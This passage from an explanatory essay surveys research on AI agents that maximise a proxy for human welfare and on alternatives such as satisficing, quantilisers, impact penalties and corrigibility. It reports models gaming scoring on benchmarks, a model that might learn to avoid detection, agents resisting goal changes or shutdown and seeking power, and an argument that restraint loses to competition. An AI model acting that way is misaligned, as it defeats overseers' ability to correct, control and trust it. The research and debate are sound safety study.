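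If this is right, the impossible tasks are the better guide to how a maximiser of total welfare would behave. A model that honestly passes every test in a programming task has finished, and gains nothing by cheating. But an agent maximising a total with no upper limit is never finished, so however well it has done by honest means, it may be able to get a higher total by other means.

Cheating also seems to depend on how developers train a model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares closely related models to study the effect of reinforcement learning. On its tasks, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that over-optimisation depends more on optimisation than on size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports both rates but treats the comparison as suggestive,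 since it covers one family of models. It does not infer a general effect of scale from the various benchmarks, because they differ in their tasks, prompts and opportunities to cheat.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives reason to doubt that models would do better if they explored more or learned more accurately which actions had earned the reward. The study trained language models in simple grid worlds designed for testing safety, where the agent sees one reward and the researchers keep a separate, hidden score. Training reliably raised the visible reward, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell.

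### Are the failures goal-directed?

A model that behaves badly might be pursuing the wrong goal, or it might just be making a mess. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the difference by giving models the same task many times. If a model makes the same mistake every time, they call the error bias. If its mistakes vary, they call it variance. Then

error = bias² + variance

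and incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 0 and a model answers 1 and then 5. Its average is 3, so bias² is 9. Both answers are 2 away from the average, so the variance is 4. The total error is 13 and incoherence is 4/13, or about 31%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their mistakes became. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response nearly every time. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. They tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy.

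They also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that looks for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their results are evidence against assuming that a capable system will be a relentless maximiser, and they agree with Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models didn't work harder for outcomes they had said they preferred. But the results apply most directly to models from 2025, and averaging several attempts made the errors more coherent. Developers also have commercial reasons to make agents more reliable on long tasks.

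Incoherence is also only the share of the error that comes from variance. If bias² falls from 70 to 4 while variance falls from 30 to 6, incoherence doubles from 30% to 60%, even though the total error drops from 100 to 10. A rising share therefore doesn't mean that models are getting worse at pursuing goals.

Hägele and colleagues themselves point out the limit that matters more for a welfare maximiser. They divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers. But they worry that it would come to dominate as models improve if the designers have written the objective badly. A more coherent agent would then pursue the wrong objective more effectively.

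### From test scores to human welfare

None of these experiments tests an agent that maximises human welfare. The pandemic simulation comes closest, since its score included health and the economy, but its inhabitants were entries in a model of infection. The other experiments concern traffic, insulin, games, chatbot answers and computer code. Reading the answers to a secret test is very different from replacing people with tiny minds, and an agent that cheated on a programming exercise might behave quite differently if lives were at stake.

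Researchers in these experiments could see the proxy fail because they had a better measure to compare it with, such as a gold reward model, a set of hidden tests or a true reward they had written themselves. The designers of a welfare maximiser would lack this advantage, because if they had a better measure of human welfare, they would presumably want the agent to maximise that instead. They could hold it back as a check, but then the agent would be maximising a measure they knew to be worse.

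People's complaints would be another check, as long as the agent couldn't suppress or shape them. METR discusses a similar difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model misbehaved so openly that METR was somewhat reassured, because a developer that catches this would probably catch more serious problems too. But METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

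## What are the alternatives to full maximisation?

If designers do not fully trust any measure of welfare, they could build an agent that pursues an imperfect one less relentlessly. They could also forbid some actions, change what the agent aims at, or leave the important choices to people. Each of these approaches prevents some, but not all, of the failures described so far.

### Stopping at good enough

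Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organisations make decisions, argued in the 1950s that they usually settle for an option that is good enough. He called this satisficing. According to *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015), he wanted a theory that suited the limited information and computing power of real organisms.

Satisficing also appeals to AI designers because it removes an agent's need to fill the galaxy with tiny contented minds. An agent that needs only 1,000 units of welfare can get them by helping people who already exist. But creating the tiny minds would also reach the target, so the agent has no reason to avoid that plan and may carry it out if it is the first one it thinks of.

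A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* points out that the agent's behaviour depends on what has to reach the target. If the expected total has to reach 1,000, the agent can stake everything on a one-in-a-million chance of a billion units, because that gamble is worth 1,000 on average. Designers can prevent this by capping the total at 1,000 before the agent takes the average, which makes the gamble worth only 0.001. But the agent is then a maximiser again, because even when it is 99.9% sure of having reached 1,000, it can raise its score by checking its work, guarding it and gathering spare resources. Eckersley thinks this is probably easy to avoid, for example by having the agent round off its probabilities or by deducting a small amount from its score for each extra action.

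Armstrong argues that an easy way for a satisficer to reach its target, if it can rewrite its code, is to become a maximiser. Another commenter gives the example of a game show contestant who wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. A satisficer would take the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is only 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for 10, which raises the expected prize to 9, so she can reach her target only by becoming a maximiser. An agent that already expects to reach its target doesn't have this reason to change, but it might still build a maximiser as a tool for reaching that target.

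*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) gives the agent a target range for several quantities without combining them into one number. If the range requires at least 30 units each of happiness, pain relief and autonomy, the agent can't pursue happiness alone. The designers still have to make trade-offs when they choose the range. The targets apply to averages, so tossing a coin between 60 units of autonomy and none meets a target of 30. The agent uses safety criteria to choose among the policies that meet its targets, and these criteria would have to rule out the coin toss.

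### Choosing better plans more often

A soft maximiser chooses a plan more often the higher it scores, but doesn't always choose the best one. A common rule is

P(plan) = e^(β × score of that plan) / Σ over plans e^(β × score)

When β is zero, the agent picks at random. As β grows, it behaves more like a maximiser. If β is 1 and three plans score 10, 9 and 0, the agent chooses them about 73%, 27% and 0.003% of the time.

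This helps against what economists call the winner's curse. The highest bidder at an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth, and the highest-scoring plan often ranks first because of an error in its score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that for many ways of selecting a model's answers, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stricter. So if stricter selection helps at first and then does harm, there is a single best setting. But the paper's method of finding that setting uses true scores as well as proxy scores, and the designers of a welfare maximiser don't have true scores.

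*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested soft selection on a simulated robot arm. The robot's control model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time. A checker predicted the result of each one and scored it for safety and progress. Khattar and colleagues deliberately gave the checker one of three kinds of error and ran each of 60 tasks ten times. Without a checker, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3% of attempts.

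| Error in the checker | Safe completions: top score, then soft selection | Rule violations: top score, then soft selection |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts that the arm responds too weakly | 48.7%, 53.0% | 7.8%, 5.2% |
| Predicts that the arm responds too strongly | 47.8%, 52.2% | 9.5%, 7.2% |
| Misjudges where objects are | 44.5%, 45.8% | 9.8%, 8.2% |

The table uses a different β for each error because no single setting was best for all of them. Very soft selection lost most of the benefit of having a checker. Khattar and colleagues call soft selection a modest mitigation, which seems fair.

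It would protect much less against an enormous error. If the agent misreads one plan's score as 1,000, it chooses that plan almost every time. The agent can also pick a bad plan because there are so many of them. If β is still 1 and the agent has one plan that scores 10, one that scores 9 and 100,000 that score 0, it picks one of the worthless plans about 77% of the time.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the score of answers that are unlike the ones a model usually gives. This could catch the plan whose value was misread as 1,000, since a reward model is more likely to misjudge a bizarre plan. But a new cure for a disease is unusual too, so the agent would also tend to undervalue good new ideas.

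### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilisation, a method that limits the damage from even enormous errors. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the method. A quantiliser starts with a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as what a person would do in its place. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best 10%, and picks one of them at random, favouring those more common in the original distribution.

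No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. The agent's expected harm is therefore at most ten times as high too:

Σ P(agent takes action) × harm ≤ 10 × Σ P(action in trusted distribution) × harm

If the agent keeps only the best 1% of plans, it is at most a hundred times as likely as people to choose any particular plan. This limit holds however wrong the scores are. If people would choose a plan that the agent misreads once in a million times, a quantiliser that keeps the best 10% chooses it at most once in 100,000 times, even if its score is a trillion. MIRI gives the example of a system that could cut cancer rates by making some other fatal disease more common. People hardly ever do this, so a quantiliser would be unlikely to do it, even if the plan scored well.

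*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. It also asks where designers would get a distribution they can trust. The guarantee offers little protection if ordinary actions can be catastrophic. Suppose the designers copy how heads of government behave in a crisis, which includes a 1% chance of starting a war that kills a billion people. The expected harm is ten million deaths. For a quantiliser that picks from the best 10% of actions, the guarantee allows ten times that, or a hundred million. The agent reaches this limit if starting the war scores well enough to fall within the best 10%, because the chance of war then rises from 1% to 10%.

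Small risks also build up over many decisions. If a person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe with each decision, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 100,000 decisions is about 10%. For a quantiliser with a one-in-100,000 chance per decision, the chance is about 63%. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games.

The guarantee also depends on the trusted actions being human ones. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) argues that agents tend to seek power if changing their utility function can redirect their choices, and it covers quantilisers. Suppose being switched off leads to one possible outcome and staying on leads to 99, and the designers treat all 100 as equally ordinary. For most utility functions, the best ten outcomes all require the agent to stay on. A distribution based on what people do could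 correct this, but only if people in the agent's place would let themselves be switched off.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) identifies another gap in the guarantee, which limits how much harm the agent adds but doesn't preserve benefits that the score leaves out. Suppose half of people's actions add 100 units of value by strengthening friendships, and the other half remove 100 by damaging them. The average is zero, so the trusted distribution looks harmless. But if the agent's score counts only income, and the actions that damage friendships earn more, a quantiliser that keeps the highest-scoring half will damage friendships every time.

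Carey also tested quantilisers on three simple games with misleading scores. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forwards but got its score for leaning forwards, and an agent that maximised the score leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers did better than the maximising agents in all three games. A quantiliser clearly beat an agent that just copied people only in the hopping game. Copying worked somewhat better in the other two.

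### Forbidden actions and small risks

A more direct way to stop an agent from killing people to raise a total is to forbid it. Under a side constraint in Nozick's sense, the agent may not kill anyone or act on them without their consent, however much welfare this would produce. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a design that first limits harm to those the agent affects, and the agent uses its objective only to choose among the actions that satisfy this limit. The paper contrasts this with an earlier design that puts the task first and reduces side effects only as far as a small loss in performance allows.

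But an agent forbidden to take even a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone can't drive an ambulance or give a vaccine, just as an infinite penalty for violating autonomy stopped it from calling a lift. Doing nothing may not be safe either, since a patient could die while the agent waits.

Designers could instead allow any action whose chance of killing someone is below a limit of 1 in a million. The agent could then divide a plan with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone into 2,000 steps, each with a chance of about 1 in 2 million. If the limit applies separately to each person, the agent could also expose all eight billion people to a risk of 1 in 2 million, and about 4,000 of them would die. If the limit applies to everything the agent ever does, an agent that runs hospitals will soon reach it and have to stop work, even though stopping would kill patients.

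A maximiser also has a reason to go right up to any limit. If one plan is perfectly safe and yields 100 units, and another has a 0.9-in-a-million chance of killing someone and yields 100.1, the agent chooses the second. A careful person wouldn't take that risk for so little. People usually ask whether a risk is reasonable, given who benefits and who bears it. Most of us accept a small risk from other people's cars because we use the roads too, but we wouldn't accept the same risk from a neighbour who juggled knives over the fence. Judging risk this way is sensible, but it brings back the weighing of benefits that the constraint was supposed to exclude.

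The constraint also depends on the agent's predictions. Khattar and colleagues tested a rule that barred a robot from any action its checker predicted to be unsafe, using saved decisions in which the checker misjudged where objects were. The robot made 95 unsafe choices that the checker missed when choosing from five candidate actions, and 161 when choosing from 75. With more candidates, it found more actions that looked safe and scored well but were unsafe. A very capable agent would search through far more than 75 plans, so even a rare mistake about what counts as killing or consent could matter a great deal.

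### Penalties for changing too much

Designers can't list every harm in advance, so some have tried to discourage large changes of any kind. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) measures a change by how it affects what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. The designers choose a set of these goals, which may be random, and penalise any action that raises or lowers the agent's ability to pursue them. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets it out, the agent maximises

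reward − λ × (Σ over other goals |attainable score after the action − attainable score after doing nothing| ÷ scale)

The scale can be the total of the scores still attainable if the agent does nothing, and λ reflects how much the designers care about impact.

For example, a robot delivering post could score 10 on each of three other goals: growing flowers, carrying stones and painting the fence. Driving straight through the flower bed earns a reward of 8 but lowers these scores to 4, 7 and 10. The total change is 9 out of 30, or 0.3. If λ is 10, the penalty is 3, which leaves the robot with 5. Taking the path changes nothing and earns 6, so the robot takes the path although nobody told it that flowers matter. If λ is 5, driving through the flower bed leaves it with 6.5, so it does that instead.

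The penalty also discourages an agent from gathering power. If the robot built a huge computer that raised each of its other scores from 10 to 1,000, the total change would be 2,970, which is 99 times the original total of 30. With λ at 10, the penalty would be 990. In the 2019 paper's small grid worlds, agents with this penalty did their tasks and avoided side effects even when the other goals were random.

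An agent that maximises total welfare could still decide that a few trillion happy minds are worth a penalty of 990. A very large λ would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from eradicating a disease, because that also changes a great deal. The penalty also protects the wrong options because, as Heitzig and Potham and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* both observe, it measures what the agent can do. Locking a person in a room may leave the robot just as able to grow flowers, carry stones and paint fences, in which case there would be no penalty.

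### Protecting the lowest value

A plain sum let the agent put all its resources into happiness. A designer could instead have it raise whichever value is lowest, a rule known as maximin. But if autonomy is lowest and very hard to raise, the agent will give up almost everything else for a trivial improvement. Soft maximin is less extreme:

score = −(1/k) × log Σ over values e^(−k × amount)

Suppose happiness and pain relief are at 10 and autonomy is at 1. If k is 1, a tiny rise in autonomy counts about 8,100 times as much as the same rise in happiness. If k is 0.1, it counts about 2.5 times as much. The agent no longer ignores autonomy, but choosing k still means choosing exchange rates between the values, and the amounts must still be measured in comparable units.

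An agent that maximises a sum goes wrong when its happiness meter reads too high for some worthless device. Under soft maximin, a meter that reads too low can do just as much damage. For example, if the agent can't detect the kind of autonomy that people in a monastery have, it may keep trying to free them.

### Asking and waiting

Eckersley's theorem suggests giving the agent a partial order over outcomes, which leaves some comparisons open. When a comparison is open, the agent can ask people or wait. It could instead choose at random among the options that are likely enough to be best. Eckersley thinks it would still sometimes break a principle that people care about, but it wouldn't keep breaking the same one.

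Asking only works if the agent notices that it should, and current agents aren't reliable at this. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) tested several trained versions of a small agent on tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant, and none had learned to ask. The paper concludes that agents have to learn about vagueness from examples of it. It also cites a study by Li, in which leading agents repeated an operation in 56% to 74% of cases when it was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. An agent that did this with a bank transfer could pay somebody twice.

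These are ordinary software tasks, and better training may fix the failures. An agent could also learn to ask which contact a user means without learning to ask whether it should replace everybody with happier minds. The second question would probably arise even if every instruction were clear.

### Accepting correction

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it, including by changing its goals or switching it off. An agent in an assistance game may stop deferring to people once it becomes confident about what they want, but designers of a corrigible agent want it to accept correction even when it is confident that people are wrong. Corrigibility would help with nearly every failure described so far, because people could stop the agent when they saw something going wrong, such as the first motionless humans under constant stimulation.

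An agent that accepts correction is hard to build, because an agent that tries to raise a total will expect a lower total if somebody changes its goal. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates an agent that makes petrol cars until people press a button and then makes electric ones. The agent accepts this change but still has an incentive to protect its reward function from other changes. When it can create a successor with a different reward for electric cars, it is indifferent to doing so if the successor would keep making petrol cars until somebody pressed the button. Otherwise, it avoids creating the successor. People can therefore correct such an agent in the way its designers planned, but it may resist corrections the designers didn't think of.

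A corrigible agent that follows instructions doesn't need a formula for human welfare, because people decide what is worth doing and can change their minds. This is a great advantage, but it is lost if someone instructs the agent to maximise total happiness. How well the agent behaves also depends on the people it obeys. An agent that belongs to a dictator will help him find his opponents, one that belongs to a company will serve the shareholders, and one that follows the majority may do to a minority whatever the majority wants.

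Designers can forbid the agent to obey certain orders, but in those cases its own judgement overrides people's. They can require several people to agree before it does anything drastic, though someone has to choose those people and settle their disagreements. Future generations can't give instructions at all. OpenAI ranks its own instructions to its models above those of developers and users, which is clear enough for a product but would be much harder to defend for an agent that could decide how everybody lives.

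### What the maximiser would answer

A defender of maximisation can object that restraint lets people die. Suppose an agent's best plan would prevent ten million deaths from disease, while the average plan among its best 10% would prevent two million. If the agent chooses at random from the best 10%, then on average eight million people die whom the best plan would have saved. They have at least as strong a complaint as anyone harmed by a mistake in the agent's formula.

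*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that satisficers and quantilisers would perform significantly worse because they limit all of an agent's planning, and that they probably wouldn't be worth using as a safety measure. It describes limiting how far ahead an agent plans as more promising, since this needn't weaken the agent over shorter periods. The paper cites 2025 experiments in which giving language model agents approval for each step, instead of rewards for later results, avoided some kinds of cheating that take several steps. But the approver has to judge whether a step will turn out well, and nobody may be able to judge that for a plan that takes a century.

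The argument about lost lives assumes that the agent's estimates are right. If the plan that seems to prevent ten million deaths scores well only because of an error, restraint may lose nothing and could prevent a disaster. The robot experiments provide evidence for both sides. Across all 60 tasks, a flawed checker with 75 candidates still raised safe completions from 43.8% to 47.0%, so the extra optimisation helped overall. But on one group of tasks involving human safety, raising the number of candidates from 30 to 75 lowered safe completions from 82% to 70%. Khattar and colleagues picked that group because the effect was strong there.

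Restraint can also cost very little even by the maximiser's own standard, as the compromise that reserves 0.01% of resources for humans would.

The maximiser's other argument is about competition. If two agents start with equal resources, and one grows by 10% a year while the other's restraint limits it to 8%, the first has 2.5 times as much as the second after 50 years. It may then be able to ignore the second, or take what it has. A company that expects this will be tempted to remove the restraints from its own agent before a rival does.

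That is a real danger, but it gives people a reason to restrain the other agent too, such as through laws or agreements between developers. Removing the first agent's restraints wouldn't help anyone if both agents were then maximising a flawed measure of welfare. The unrestrained agent also might not win. As a commenter on Armstrong's post points out, an agent that tries to take over the world will provoke opposition and may be defeated, while one that asks for only a little is more likely to get it.
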